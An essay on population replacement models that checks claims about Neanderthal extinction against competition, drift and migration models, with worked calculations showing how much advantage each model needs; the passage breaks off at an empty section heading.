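# Why simple population replacement models overstate inevitability

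## What replacement models say and what they assume

A population replacement model describes mathematically how one population's share of a place, niche or role grows until the other's is gone. Ecologists build such models for competing species, geneticists for variants of a gene, and epidemiologists for strains of a virus. Researchers have also applied them to the Neanderthals, who disappeared from Europe roughly 40,000 years ago as modern humans spread there. Similar reasoning appears in accounts of colonised peoples and in arguments about whether AI systems will take over from humans. Each case has a resident population, which is already in place, and a newcomer population, whose share is growing.

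Most of these models depend on a difference in fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, distinguish two common meanings. Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to produce over a full life cycle. Relative fitness compares one type's contribution to the next generation with another's. A replacement model requires only relative fitness, usually expressed as an advantage, s, which is the newcomer's growth rate minus the resident's.

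### The constant-advantage equation

Let p be the newcomer's share of the two populations together. If both populations grow or shrink at constant rates, the share changes according to

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) gives the curve its S shape. With s = 0.05, a newcomer population at 1 per cent of the total gains about 0.05 percentage points each generation, because it has so few members to multiply. At 50 per cent it gains 1.25 points. After that the gains shrink, because fewer residents remain to replace.

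Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) turns the S-curve into a straight line. The left side becomes the rate of change of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the newcomer's share, and the right side becomes s alone, so the log-odds rise by s every generation. This happens because p/(1 − p) is the number of newcomers per resident, and when two populations each grow exponentially, their ratio does too. Fink and Manhart (2026) point out in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* that this slope is the standard selection coefficient of population genetics.

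In the model, an advantage of s = 0.05 raises a group's share from 1 to 99 per cent in about 184 generations, or 4,600 years for a species with a 25-year generation. The log-odds of the share rise by s each generation. They must go from ln(1/99), or −4.595, to +4.595, a change of 9.19, which takes 9.19/s generations.

| Newcomer's share | Rise in log-odds | Generations at s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
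| 1 to 10 per cent | 2.40 | 48 |
| 10 to 50 per cent | 2.20 | 44 |
| 50 to 90 per cent | 2.20 | 44 |
| 90 to 99 per cent | 2.40 | 48 |
| 99 to 99.9 per cent | 2.31 | 46 |

For about a quarter of the 184 generations the newcomers make up less than a tenth of the total.

Some real replacements follow this curve closely. Valaška and Boďová (2026), in *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition*, fitted straight lines to the log-odds of coronavirus variants in the United Kingdom. The Delta variant gained on Alpha at 0.107 per day, and Omicron BA.1 later gained on Delta at 0.237 per day. A variant would go from 1 to 99 per cent in about 86 days at the first rate and about 39 days at the second.

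A good straight-line fit does not show that the faster strain's advantage was constant during the replacement, let alone that it will stay constant afterwards. In an epidemic, that advantage depends on how many people can still be infected, so it changes as immunity builds. Valaška and Boďová simulated such epidemics with a different delay before each strain's cases were recorded. One run produced an almost perfectly straight line, with an R² of 0.9999 (1 would be a perfect fit), but its slope was 31 per cent too steep.

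### When two competitors both persist

The standard model of two competing species allows both to persist, whereas the constant-advantage equation does not. In this model, the Lotka–Volterra equations, species 1 grows at the rate r₁x₁(1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂)/K₁), and species 2 follows the same equation with the labels swapped. Here x is the number of individuals, r sets the pace of growth, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the place can sustain. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much a member of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with how much a member of species 1 does. For species with equal carrying capacities, *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) gives the outcomes: both persist if both coefficients lie between 0 and 1, either can win depending on the starting numbers if both exceed 1, and otherwise one excludes the other. With unequal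 capacities, both persist when a₁₂ is below K₁/K₂ and a₂₁ is below K₂/K₁. Under these conditions, each species can grow when it is rare and the other is at its carrying capacity. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) endorses this test of growth when rare for pairs of species, except under strong Allee effects, where a population that does well at normal numbers cannot recover once it becomes sparse. Being evenly matched is not enough for coexistence, because at least one species must compete with itself more than it competes with the other, according to the *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024).

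### Five assumptions

A modeller can rule out coexistence through the choice of assumptions. In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, Flores gives Neanderthals and modern humans the same birth rate, lets each additional person of either kind reduce that rate by the same amount, and gives modern humans a slightly lower death rate. Each group then crowds the other as much as it crowds itself, so both competition coefficients equal 1, and the lower death rate gives modern humans the higher carrying capacity. Under these assumptions the Neanderthals must disappear, however small the gap in mortality. Flores concludes that their extinction "seems unavoidable", and the result holds when he adds migration by modern humans. He also calls the basic model crude and acknowledges that climate, resources and random fluctuations might change its rates. The mathematics is sound, but it cannot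 show whether the two groups shared a single niche and had a permanent mortality gap in Ice Age Europe.

Five assumptions carry most of the weight in the constant-advantage equation:

- The advantage is constant. It does not depend on the date, on the surroundings or on how common the newcomers have become. *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) traces the straight-line result to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, whose model had constant fitness, and contrasts it with epidemics, where fitness shifts. If residents copy whatever gives the newcomers their edge, or conditions change, the advantage can shrink to nothing before the replacement is complete.
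- Both populations are closed, so their sizes change only through births and deaths. Steady arrivals can raise the newcomers' share with no advantage at all, which is how Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, account for the Neanderthals, and why one method in *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants* has a separate term for migration.
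- The resident is passive. Its members go on living, breeding and dying as before, whatever happens to their share. A population that recognises the threat can organise resistance, which may reduce the advantage or reverse it.
- Everyone lives in one well-mixed space, where each newcomer competes equally with each resident. Distance, terrain or separate habitats can leave refuges in which the resident holds out because the newcomer is absent, weaker or slower to arrive.
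- No rule or outside actor intervenes. A third party can alter the growth of either side: Gill, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, report that selection on coronavirus variants changed after British Columbia imposed a "circuit breaker" in March 2021 to halt two of them.

Copying, resistance and outside intervention can each change s while the replacement is under way. Projecting an early measurement of s forward therefore assumes that none of them will happen. That assumption may be fair for bacteria in a flask, but it needs much more defence for people who can see what is happening to them and have many generations in which to act.

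### Three claims in the word "inevitable"

Someone who calls a replacement inevitable may mean that the winner is certain, that the loser will disappear entirely, or that all this will happen by some date. These claims need different evidence.

If neither population has an advantage, chance determines which one replaces the other. Their shares fluctuate at random, a process called neutral drift, until one population reaches fixation, a share of 100 per cent. Each population's probability of reaching fixation equals its starting share. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, simulated a chain of 100 bands, half Neanderthal and half modern human, in which a neighbouring band replaced any band that died. When both kinds had an even chance of winning a contested place, each was about equally likely to take over the chain. When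 modern humans had a 52 per cent chance, they were virtually certain to take it over. A small advantage can therefore determine which population wins, provided that the advantage lasts and the newcomers are already numerous.

A lone newcomer is in a much weaker position. Smith and colleagues describe the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that a single individual with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of founding a lasting lineage. If s = 0.05, about nine in ten such lineages die out by chance despite their advantage. Being new is also no advantage in itself. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* reports an experiment in which the native plant could increase from low numbers in stands of the introduced one, in both wet and dry soil.

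On the constant-advantage curve, the newcomers' share never reaches 100 per cent. With s = 0.05, it takes 46 generations to go from 99 to 99.9 per cent and another 46 to reach 99.99. Real populations consist of whole individuals, so the last resident does eventually die. In a combined population of 10,000, the curve falls to a single resident about 276 generations after the newcomers stood at 1 per cent. Even then, the residents' DNA may survive through interbreeding, which the model does not count. Present-day people outside Africa carry between 1 and 4 per cent Neanderthal DNA, by the estimates that Shultz and colleagues cite, and most experts take this as a sign of interbreeding. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* treats the whole replacement as interbreeding that followed repeated small immigrations of modern humans into Neanderthal communities.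 A model that assigns every individual to one of two groups records total replacement here, although some Neanderthals have living descendants.

The date of replacement is usually the least reliable claim. Going from 1 to 99 per cent takes 9.19/s generations, where s is the advantage, so halving the advantage doubles the time, and an advantage of 0.001 needs more than 9,000 generations. Everything that produces the advantage would have to last that whole time. Shultz and colleagues doubt that ecological conditions usually stay stable long enough for neutral drift to complete a replacement between species, and the same doubt applies to replacement driven by a very slight advantage.

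Flores's dates show that a model can get the timing wrong even when the direction of replacement is secure. He defines the extinction time as one divided by the difference between the two populations' death rates, matches it to a disappearance lasting 5,000 to 10,000 years, and infers that modern humans' mortality was between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent lower. But by his equation, the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans falls only to 37 per cent of its starting value in that time. If Neanderthals began as 99 per cent of the population, they would still be 97 per cent of it at their supposed extinction. Falling from 99 to 1 per cent would require either 46,000 to 92,000 years or a difference in death rates about nine times as large as the one he infers. Neanderthals still die out in the corrected version, but the correction changes how large an advantage archaeologists should expect to find.

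### Falling shares, falling numbers and displacement

A population can lose share while it grows. In a simple example, there are 10,000 residents and 100 newcomers, and the newcomers' growth rate is higher by 0.05 per generation. If the residents grow at 1 per cent a generation and the newcomers at 6 per cent, compounded continuously, then after 100 generations the residents have nearly tripled to about 27,000, but there are about 40,000 newcomers. If the residents instead decline at 5 per cent a generation while the newcomers' numbers stay level, only 67 residents remain alongside the 100 newcomers after the same period. In both cases, the residents' share falls from 99 to 40 per cent along the same curve.

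An observer needs the total as well as the share to tell the two apart. Gill and colleagues do this for virus variants by multiplying each variant's share by the number of reported cases. The total cannot be calculated from a model that contains only relative fitness. As Smith and colleagues explain, the modeller sets the population size from outside, so the population in such a model never shrinks, however low its fitness falls. Fink and Manhart likewise use relative fitness for questions about fixation and absolute fitness for questions about extinction. Share and numbers are more closely linked once the combined population has reached a fixed carrying capacity, because each further gain in the newcomers' numbers then means an equal loss in the residents'.

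Extinction also differs from displacement, the loss of land, resources or power. The share p is based only on a count of members, not on who holds the farmland or makes the decisions. A people can therefore lose nearly all its territory to a group that is still a minority, and can later recover its numbers without getting the territory back. A chart of population shares would make this loss look mild. A group can also lose one place without dying out. The native plant can exclude its introduced relative from a patch of ground, but the two still share the wider remnants of oak savanna.

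## The case that a lasting advantage brings replacement

*Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) reports that modern humans reached Europe about 44,000 years ago and that no reliably dated Neanderthal site there is younger than 39,000 years. By then Neanderthals had lived through at least two cycles of glacial and warmer conditions, so many researchers look for the cause of their disappearance in something modern humans did better. They argue that the two groups needed the same food and land, that modern humans had a lasting advantage in getting or using them, and that even a slight lasting advantage ends in replacement.

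The evidence on diet partly supports the claim of shared needs. Roberts and Bricher cite chemical studies of bone suggesting that Neanderthals and modern humans were both among the top carnivores of the last ice age, the main difference being that modern humans ate more fish. They also cite archaeologists who found more forest animals at Neanderthal sites, which would mean that the two groups often hunted in different places.

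### How a slight edge leads to total replacement

In Flores's model, modern humans always have a higher growth rate per head than Neanderthals, however many there are of each. The two groups cannot coexist at steady numbers, because both growth rates would then have to be zero. If Neanderthals lived alone at steady numbers, their growth rate would be zero, so any modern humans who arrived would have a positive rate and would multiply. The only stable population therefore consists entirely of modern humans. Flores presents this as a mathematical statement of competitive exclusion, the principle that two species with the same needs cannot share a place indefinitely.

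The argument holds even if the advantage varies. The log-odds of the newcomers' share rise each generation by that generation's advantage, so the change over time depends only on the total. Going from 1 to 99 per cent takes a total of 9.19. Generations in which the newcomers are at a disadvantage delay the rise but don't prevent it, provided that gains in other generations outweigh the losses. At 25 years to a generation, an average advantage of 0.046 per generation produces that rise in 5,000 years, and an average of 0.023 in 10,000.

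### Small differences in mortality

The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled the replacement in 1989, and later accounts often credit him with showing that a 2 per cent difference in mortality would have eliminated the Neanderthals in about a thousand years. That result depends on what the 2 per cent is a percentage of. If it means 2 per cent fewer deaths among modern humans, and people live for 30 to 40 years on average, as Flores assumes, the constant-advantage equation gives 14,000 to 18,000 years for modern humans' share of the population to rise from 1 to 99 per cent. If it means two fewer deaths a year for every hundred people, the same rise takes only about 460 years, but that is an enormous difference when about three in a hundred normally die each year. To finish in a thousand years, modern humans would need mortality 28 to 37 per cent below the Neanderthals'. Zubrow's figure therefore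 does not prove that a tiny relative difference in mortality brings extinction within a millennium, at least under a constant advantage.

Once Flores's definition of extinction time is corrected, modern humans need mortality 2.8 to 7.4 per cent lower than Neanderthals', not 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in 5,000 to 10,000 years. Flores also pointed out that his mortality ratio, 0.992 to 0.997, matched a ratio of 0.995 from toolmaking. Neanderthals struck 111 blows over four stages to make a flint knife, and early modern Europeans struck 251 over nine, so both averaged about 28 blows per stage, and 0.995 is the ratio of the two averages. But blows per stage have no evident connection with death rates, and the corrected mortality ratio, 0.926 to 0.972, no longer matches.

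Archaeologists could easily miss a mortality gap of a few per cent. Shultz and colleagues make the same point about fitness in general, arguing that a slight net difference could be the combined effect of hundreds of minute genetic features. This makes the competition hypothesis as difficult to confirm as it is to refute by comparing tools or skeletons.

### Inferring competition from where people lived

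In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) looked for evidence of competition between Neanderthals and modern humans without assuming that either group had an advantage. They used dated archaeological sites, simulations of Europe's climate in three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago, and an algorithm to identify the temperatures, rainfall and terrain in which each group lived. They then took the conditions in which Neanderthals had lived during a severe cold phase, 40,200 to 38,600 years ago, and mapped where those conditions occurred in the milder climate that followed.

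According to the projection, the land suitable for Neanderthals should have expanded, but their sites retreated to the Mediterranean while modern humans spread into a wider range of conditions than before. Banks and colleagues conclude that the climate cannot explain the retreat and that competition probably does. They do not estimate how large an advantage modern humans had.

Banks and colleagues had only five sites on which to test their projection of where Neanderthals lived in the milder period. Depending on how strictly they defined suitable land, the projection captured three or four of the five while covering 46 to 65 per cent of the map. They describe this as significantly better than chance, but the probabilities they list run from 0.06 to 0.14, all above the usual limit of 0.05. These are also the probabilities that a random map would capture more sites than the projection. The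 usual test uses the probability that a random map would capture at least as many, which is between 0.28 and 0.43.

Later dating raises a more serious problem, because the southern Neanderthals whose retreat Banks and colleagues mapped may already have been gone when the milder period began 38,600 years ago. The youngest reliable Neanderthal site that Roberts and Bricher report is older than that. They describe a 2013 reassessment of 11 Iberian sites with late dates, which found that nine had unsuitable carbon samples and the other two were more than 10,000 years older than earlier estimates.

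Roberts and Bricher address the climate question by plotting estimated Neanderthal numbers in Iberia against temperature. The numbers held up in cold periods before modern humans arrived and fell in moderate temperatures afterwards, which favours competition over climate as the explanation. However, the estimates come from an earlier simulation in which Iberian Neanderthals lasted until about 38,000 years ago, so the revised dates weaken this evidence as well.

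### An advantage that feeds on itself

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) argue in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any inborn superiority. They start from the Lotka–Volterra equations but let each population's carrying capacity depend on its culture level, a single number that might stand for the size or sophistication of its toolkit. A larger population produces more innovations, which raise its culture level and let the same land feed still more people, who innovate further. The process also runs in reverse, because a small population loses skills faster than it replaces them. A population on its own can therefore settle at either a large size with a high culture level or a small size with a low one.

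*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) extends the model across space and replaces the culture level with a count of skilled people. In one of its main simulations, a place supports 20 people when fewer than 11 are skilled and 50 otherwise, in arbitrary units of density. About half of any settled population is skilled, so two groups that have the same abilities and differ only in their history can stay at different sizes. A group of 20 has 10 skilled members, one too few to reach the higher limit, and stays at 20, while a group of 50 has 25 and stays at 50.

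If these groups compete, and each person takes up half as much room from the other group as from their own, 50 newcomers take up 25 residents' places. The land supports only 20 residents at their level of skill, so the residents die out. Twenty residents take up only 10 of the newcomers' 50 places, which leaves the newcomers room to grow.

A small party of newcomers can displace a larger resident group because its culture gives it a higher carrying capacity. But its culture level may fall before its numbers have grown enough to sustain it. Gilpin and colleagues accordingly find that replacement is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes. It is also more likely when a cultural lead makes a group a stronger competitor as well as raising its carrying capacity. According to Popular Archaeology's summary of the study, a wider cultural lead lets a smaller party succeed.

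In Wakano and colleagues' equations, two extra skilled members can determine whether a small group grows. Without competitors, and at the growth rate used in the simulations, a group of 20 newcomers with 12 skilled members instead of the usual 10 gains more skilled members as it grows and reaches 50. If population growth were much slower than the turnover of skills, the extra two would not be enough and the group would settle back at 20.

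Replacement in this model depends on two further conditions, the first being that the two groups' needs overlap enough. With the figures above, each newcomer must take up at least 0.4 of a resident's place, the ratio of the low carrying capacity to the high one. If each takes up only 0.1, about 15 residents survive alongside 48 newcomers. Wakano and colleagues call this outcome assimilation because they expect interbreeding to absorb the smaller group.

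Replacement also requires that the higher culture level be easy enough to maintain. By Wakano and colleagues' approximate formula, replacement occurs in this example if a population of fewer than about 30 can sustain the skills. If the skills need a slightly larger population, the newcomers' frontier retreats, their dense populations collapse, and both groups end up everywhere with populations of about 13. The newcomers start with the same lead in either case, but lose it in the second because too few of them remain skilled where the two groups meet.

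When replacement occurs, it comes in two waves. Modern humans first spread through land that Neanderthals do not fully use, and the two groups live side by side at low density. A slower wave of dense, skilled populations then replaces the Neanderthals. Wakano and colleagues match these waves to two sets of stone tools, the later of which has many more small blades. They predict that coexistence lasted longer farther from where modern humans entered. In western Europe and the Zagros and Caucasus regions, however, archaeologists have not found the expected sequence of tools. Wakano and colleagues reply that sparse early settlers may have left too few small blades to find, which is possible but makes the prediction harder to test.

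Wakano and colleagues give modern humans a lead at the outset by starting Africa at the high density and Eurasia at the low one, and they concede that this may be "special pleading". Replacement still occurs in their model when only the modern humans nearest the border start at high density. It can also occur when both groups start at the low density, provided that enough of the modern humans are already skilled. But modern humans must have some cultural lead from the start, and Neanderthals in the model cannot learn the newcomers' skills.

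### Adding a changing climate

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated the movements of Neanderthals and modern humans through the changing climate of the last ice age. Abrupt shifts in temperature and vegetation mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but were not major drivers of the Neanderthals' overall extinction between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago. Timmermann also varied the model's settings, and the simulated extinction was realistic only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food. The abstract gives no figure for how much better.

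Timmermann's institute went further in a press release, which Popular Archaeology published as *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, and announced that only competition could explain the disappearance. Within this model, the runs count against climate as a sufficient cause and against the idea that a barely perceptible advantage would have been enough. They do not show that modern humans were better at finding food, because Timmermann set that advantage as an input.

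### A contest between bands

Shultz and colleagues' simulation of 100 bands in a line separates the effect of an advantage from the effect of chance. Neanderthals start on the left and modern humans on the right, and every band has a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each cycle. Away from the border, both neighbours of a vacant place are of the same kind, so nothing changes. At the border, the two kinds compete for the vacancy, and modern humans win with a fixed probability, w. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, continuing every run until one kind held the whole line.

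Only the position of the border matters, and it moves one place at a time, so the contest is a random walk. Let P(m) be the probability that modern humans eventually take the whole line when they hold m of the 100 places. The next move gives them a place with probability w or costs them one with probability 1 − w, so

P(m) = w · P(m + 1) + (1 − w) · P(m − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each extra place improves their chances by k times as much as the previous place did, where k = (1 − w)/w. With no places they have no chance, and with all 100 they have already won. Adding up the improvements gives

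P(m) = (1 − kᵐ) / (1 − k¹⁰⁰)

When each group starts with 50 places, modern humans win 88 per cent of the time if w is 0.51 and 98 per cent if it is 0.52. A slight bias can make their win nearly certain because it acts in hundreds of contests.

A probability of 0.52 is a larger advantage than it looks, because modern humans win 52 contests for every 48 that Neanderthals win, or about 8 per cent more. The starting numbers also matter a great deal. By the same formula, a single modern band with w = 0.52 takes over only 8 per cent of the time. Shultz and colleagues report that starting numbers do not affect the direction of replacement when w is 0.55, but they tested only starting shares between 30 and 70 per cent.

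| Modern humans' chance of winning each contest | Takeover from 1 band | Takeover from 10 bands | Takeover from 50 bands | Average life of a band, if replacement from 50 bands takes 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 4 years |
| 0.51 | 4% | 34% | 88% | 5 years |
| 0.52 | 8% | 55% | 98% | 8 years |
| 0.55 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% | 20 years |

The last column converts the simulation's cycles into years. With w = 0.55, each border move gains modern humans a tenth of a place on average, so taking 50 places needs about 500 moves. The border moves about once every 100 cycles, so replacement takes about 50,000 cycles. With no advantage, the border wanders and replacement takes about 250,000 cycles. A band lasts 100 cycles on average. If the whole replacement took 10,000 years, a band lasts 20 years when w is 0.55 but only four when neither side has an advantage. Shultz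 and colleagues reject chance alone because four years is too short for a band to raise a single generation. If bands last 20 years, replacement by chance would take at least 50,000 years.

This test also rules out the small advantage that makes the result look inevitable. At w = 0.52, the equations imply that a band lasts about eight years. If bands lasted 20 years, replacement would take about 24,000 years. To complete it in 10,000 years, modern humans must win about 55 per cent of contests, or 22 per cent more than Neanderthals win, and to complete it in 5,000 years they must win about 60 per cent.

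These figures depend on the choice of 100 bands. In a line of 400, again divided equally, modern humans would have to win about 70 per cent of contests to complete the replacement in 10,000 years if each band lasted 20 years. In a line of about 45, chance alone would complete it in the same time. Shultz and colleagues recognise that chance could explain the replacement if the population were small enough, but they do not think the evidence supports a population that small.

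They offer three other arguments for an advantage. One is that modern humans also replaced archaic populations in Africa and the Denisovans in Asia. If modern humans had an even chance of prevailing each time, they would prevail all three times with a probability of 12.5 per cent. This is only weak evidence, because a probability that high is not rare and the three outcomes may share a cause.

The path of replacement is a better argument for an advantage. Without one, Neanderthals should often have pushed deep into modern human territory before they lost. Shultz and colleagues measure these advances by adding up how far Neanderthals are past the original border in each cycle of a simulation. In two illustrative runs that began with 25 Neanderthal bands, the total was 612,486 with no advantage and 343 when modern humans won 60 per cent of contests. Archaeologists have found no Neanderthal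 fossils or tools in Africa, although people later moved from Europe into the Horn of Africa, so the route was open. The lack of such finds is evidence against an evenly matched contest along an open border, but it does not establish what the advantage was, or whether it lay in the people or in the places where each group lived.

The remaining argument draws on a genetic simulation from 2016, which put Neanderthal fitness at 0.63 or 0.39 of modern human fitness, depending on whether harmful mutations were additive or recessive. Shultz and colleagues convert these ratios into probabilities of 0.61 and 0.72 that modern humans win a contest, high enough to make replacement rapid and almost certain. A strength of this estimate is that it comes from genetics instead of from the outcome it is meant to explain. But the conversion assumes that a genetic burden on individuals reduces a band's success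 in contests by the same proportion. In the constant-advantage equation, a fitness ratio of 0.63 per generation would take modern humans from 1 to 99 per cent in about 20 generations, or 500 years. The dates suggest a much slower process, so if the disadvantage was that large, something must have reduced its effect.

### How large an advantage the models need

| Model | Advantage for modern humans |
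|---|---|
| Zubrow, as often quoted | 2 per cent difference in mortality |
| Flores | 0.3 to 0.8 per cent lower mortality; 2.8 to 7.4 per cent after correction |
| Banks and colleagues | No estimate |
| Gilpin and colleagues; Wakano and colleagues | A higher culture level at the start; in Wakano and colleagues' example, it lets land support 2.5 times as many people |
| Timmermann | Considerably better use of scarce food; no figure in the abstract |
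| Shultz and colleagues | 8 per cent more contests won for a 98 per cent chance of replacement; 22 per cent more to finish in 10,000 years with bands that last 20 years |

The entries measure different things, so nobody can rank them on one scale. An 8 per cent lead in contests, for instance, is not equivalent to an s of 0.08, because the contests occur only at the border. Still, the table does not support the common impression that competition models need only a tiny advantage. Flores's estimate, the smallest, no longer holds after the correction. In Shultz and colleagues' model, a bias that makes the winner nearly certain is still too weak to complete the replacement by their deadline.

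Several of these models also assume that modern humans had an advantage, then show its effects. Flores gives them a lower death rate, Wakano and colleagues give them a cultural head start, and Timmermann adjusts their skill at finding food until the Neanderthals disappear at the right time. The simulations show that such an advantage would have been sufficient, but archaeology and genetics have to establish whether modern humans had it. Matching the known outcome does little to identify the cause, since Roberts and Bricher use a single model to reproduce the disappearance in four simulations, each based on a different hypothesis.

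Even a sound estimate of a disadvantage would not prove that a competitor caused it. Scimex's *Did declining fertility wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes a 2019 model in which a 2.7 per cent fall in young women's fertility leads to extinction within 10,000 years. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) leave out competition and model the risks that small populations face. Shultz and colleagues suggest that the migration or larger numbers in neutral models may conceal an advantage.

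The competition models also keep the source of the advantage fixed. In Flores's equations the mortality gap never closes, and in Shultz and colleagues' simulation modern humans have the same chance of winning the last contest as the first. Gilpin and colleagues let culture rise and fall, but only through processes within each population. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that technical and social innovation can rapidly change how people live. But they treat each group's way of life as a species with a stable niche because they read the evidence as showing that such ways of life persisted through several changes of climate in this period.

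That stability has to last for most of the replacement. Suppose that modern humans start at 1 per cent of the population with an advantage of 0.046 per generation, enough to reach 99 per cent in 5,000 years. If the Neanderthals remove the advantage after 2,500 years, by copying it or otherwise, the two populations will be equal in size. From then on, only chance or a new advantage can change their shares.

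## The case that migration and small numbers are enough

Several researchers argue that modern humans needed no advantage to replace the Neanderthals, because steady migration or the Neanderthals' small numbers were enough. If they are right, the Neanderthals' disappearance is not evidence that modern humans were better at anything.

### Arrivals from one direction

Kolodny and Feldman treat Africa and Europe (which here includes the Levant) as two territories, each with a fixed number of bands. At first, all the bands in Africa are modern human and all those in Europe are Neanderthal. At every step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another band from the same territory takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe, where it has the same chance as any local band of taking the vacancy. The two kinds compete on equal terms and do not interbreed.

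In a closed population, chance could eliminate either modern humans or Neanderthals. But if only modern humans migrate into Europe, only the Neanderthals can disappear permanently, because more modern humans will arrive whenever the earlier ones die out. Replacement is therefore certain eventually, however rare the arrivals and however many Neanderthals there are.

The number of steps this takes grows with the square of the number of bands. With 100 bands in Europe, an arriving band has one chance in 100 of taking the vacancy. Once it has settled, there is one chance in 100 that its descendants will eventually hold every place, because each band is equally likely to become the ancestor of them all. On average, about 10,000 bands must arrive before one succeeds. With 200 bands, both chances halve, so about 40,000 must arrive. The time in years grows more slowly, because a continent with twice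 as many bands also loses twice as many each year. If arrivals rise in proportion to those losses, as they do in the main simulations, doubling the number of bands only doubles the time.

### When chance becomes too slow

Kolodny and Feldman compare their simulations with the archaeological record by measuring how long Neanderthals and modern humans each hold at least a tenth of Europe before the final takeover. They reject neutrality if the real overlap, which they put at 12,000 years, is among the shortest 5 per cent of simulated overlaps. With 100 bands, they would reject it only if a territory changes hands less than about once in 500 years, a probability of 5 per cent or lower per generation. The rates they cite for recent traditional societies run from 2 to 30 per cent, but those societies are settled groups of many hundreds or thousands of people who live largely by farming.

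Neutrality passes this test easily only if Europe held few groups. Five thousand people in bands of 50 make 100 groups, and so do 50,000 people in tribes of 500. But 70,000 people, the upper estimate for Neanderthals, would make 1,400 bands of 50, nearly three times the largest number that Kolodny and Feldman simulated. Because the overlap grows in proportion to the number of groups, a territory would then have to change hands about every 36 years. If the overlap lasted 5,000 years, which is closer to the dates Roberts and Bricher report for Europe, a territory would have to change hands about every 210 years with 100 groups and every 15 years with 1,400.

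The test also leaves out the wait for the successful arrival. In the main simulations, one band arrives for every ten that die, so 100,000 bands must die before 10,000 have arrived. That is about 1,000 successive bands in each of 100 territories. If a band lasts 83 years, the shortest span that the rates for traditional societies imply, the wait averages more than 80,000 years. If a band lasts 500 years, the average wait is half a million years. Modern humans had reached the Levant by about 120,000 years ago, early enough for the first wait but not the second. If one band arrived for every band that died, the average wait would fall to about 160 band lifetimes.

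Some early modern humans in Europe failed to establish themselves, as the model requires. In *Not by demography alone*, the philosophers Currie and Meneganzin (2022) describe genomes about 45,000 years old from people in Czechia and Bulgaria whose groups seem to have contributed nothing to later European populations. This only weakly supports neutrality, because small groups with an advantage often die out too.

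Shultz and colleagues rejected chance because it would have required bands to last only about four years. Their result differs from Kolodny and Feldman's mainly because the two teams arrange the bands differently. In a spatial version of their model, Kolodny and Feldman divide Europe's bands among ten parallel lines, a number they admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily. With 100 bands, each line has ten, and each territory changes hands 28 times in a typical run. If that takes 12,000 years, a band lasts about 430 years. Lines of 50 bands need 694 changes, about 25 times as many for lines five times as long. At that rate of increase, a single line of 100 bands, the arrangement Shultz and colleagues used, would need about 2,800 changes, and each band would last just over four years.

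### Certain in the end, but when?

If bands can also move from Europe to Africa, either modern humans or Neanderthals can take over, and the larger population has the better odds. Suppose modern humans are twice as numerous and every band is equally likely to send out migrants. Twice as many migrants then leave Africa as leave Europe, and each enters a population half the size, where its descendants are twice as likely to take over. In Kolodny and Feldman's simulations, the odds in favour of the larger population are close to the square of the ratio of sizes, or about four to one here. Even when the same number of bands move in each direction, Neanderthals outnumbered ten to one win in only about one run in ten.

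Allowing migration into a closed population can make replacement more or less certain, depending on who arrives. If Neanderthals, like modern humans, had had a lasting source of migrants outside Europe, neither group could have disappeared from Europe permanently.

One-way migration makes replacement certain eventually, but that could take a very long time. Kolodny and Feldman say that the Neanderthals would probably have disappeared eventually even if they had been the fitter population, unless their advantage was very large. The formula for a takeover from a single band in Shultz and colleagues' simulation suggests that the advantage need not have been very large. If Europe holds 100 bands and the two kinds are evenly matched, about 100 modern human bands must settle, on average, before one takes over. If modern humans are 1 per cent less likely than Neanderthals to fill a vacancy, about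 170 must settle. At 5 per cent the number is about 3,200, and at 10 per cent about 340,000. Even if bands last only 83 years, the 5 per cent handicap lengthens the average wait from about 80,000 years to more than two million. Neanderthals who slightly favoured their own kind when land fell vacant would therefore have been safe for all practical purposes.

### Whether unequal migration is a hidden advantage

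Shultz and colleagues object that unequal migration and unequal numbers are proxies for an advantage that the neutral model is supposed to leave out. One population may be larger because its members get more food from the same land, and it may send out more migrants because its members are better at settling new places.

This objection is strongest on the direction of migration. Kolodny and Feldman assume one-way movement because archaeologists have found no sign of Neanderthals in Africa, so their model cannot explain that absence. Shultz and colleagues treat the same absence as evidence of an advantage.

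Larger numbers, by contrast, could come from the place instead of the people. If Africa's capacity to support more bands decided the outcome, Neanderthals would have replaced modern humans had the two groups swapped continents before they met. Modern humans with better skills could have won from either continent. Kolodny and Feldman's model is neutral about the people but not about where they live. Currie and Meneganzin make a similar point when they call Africa's larger base of bands an environmental factor, which the model implicitly includes.

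### Small and inbred populations

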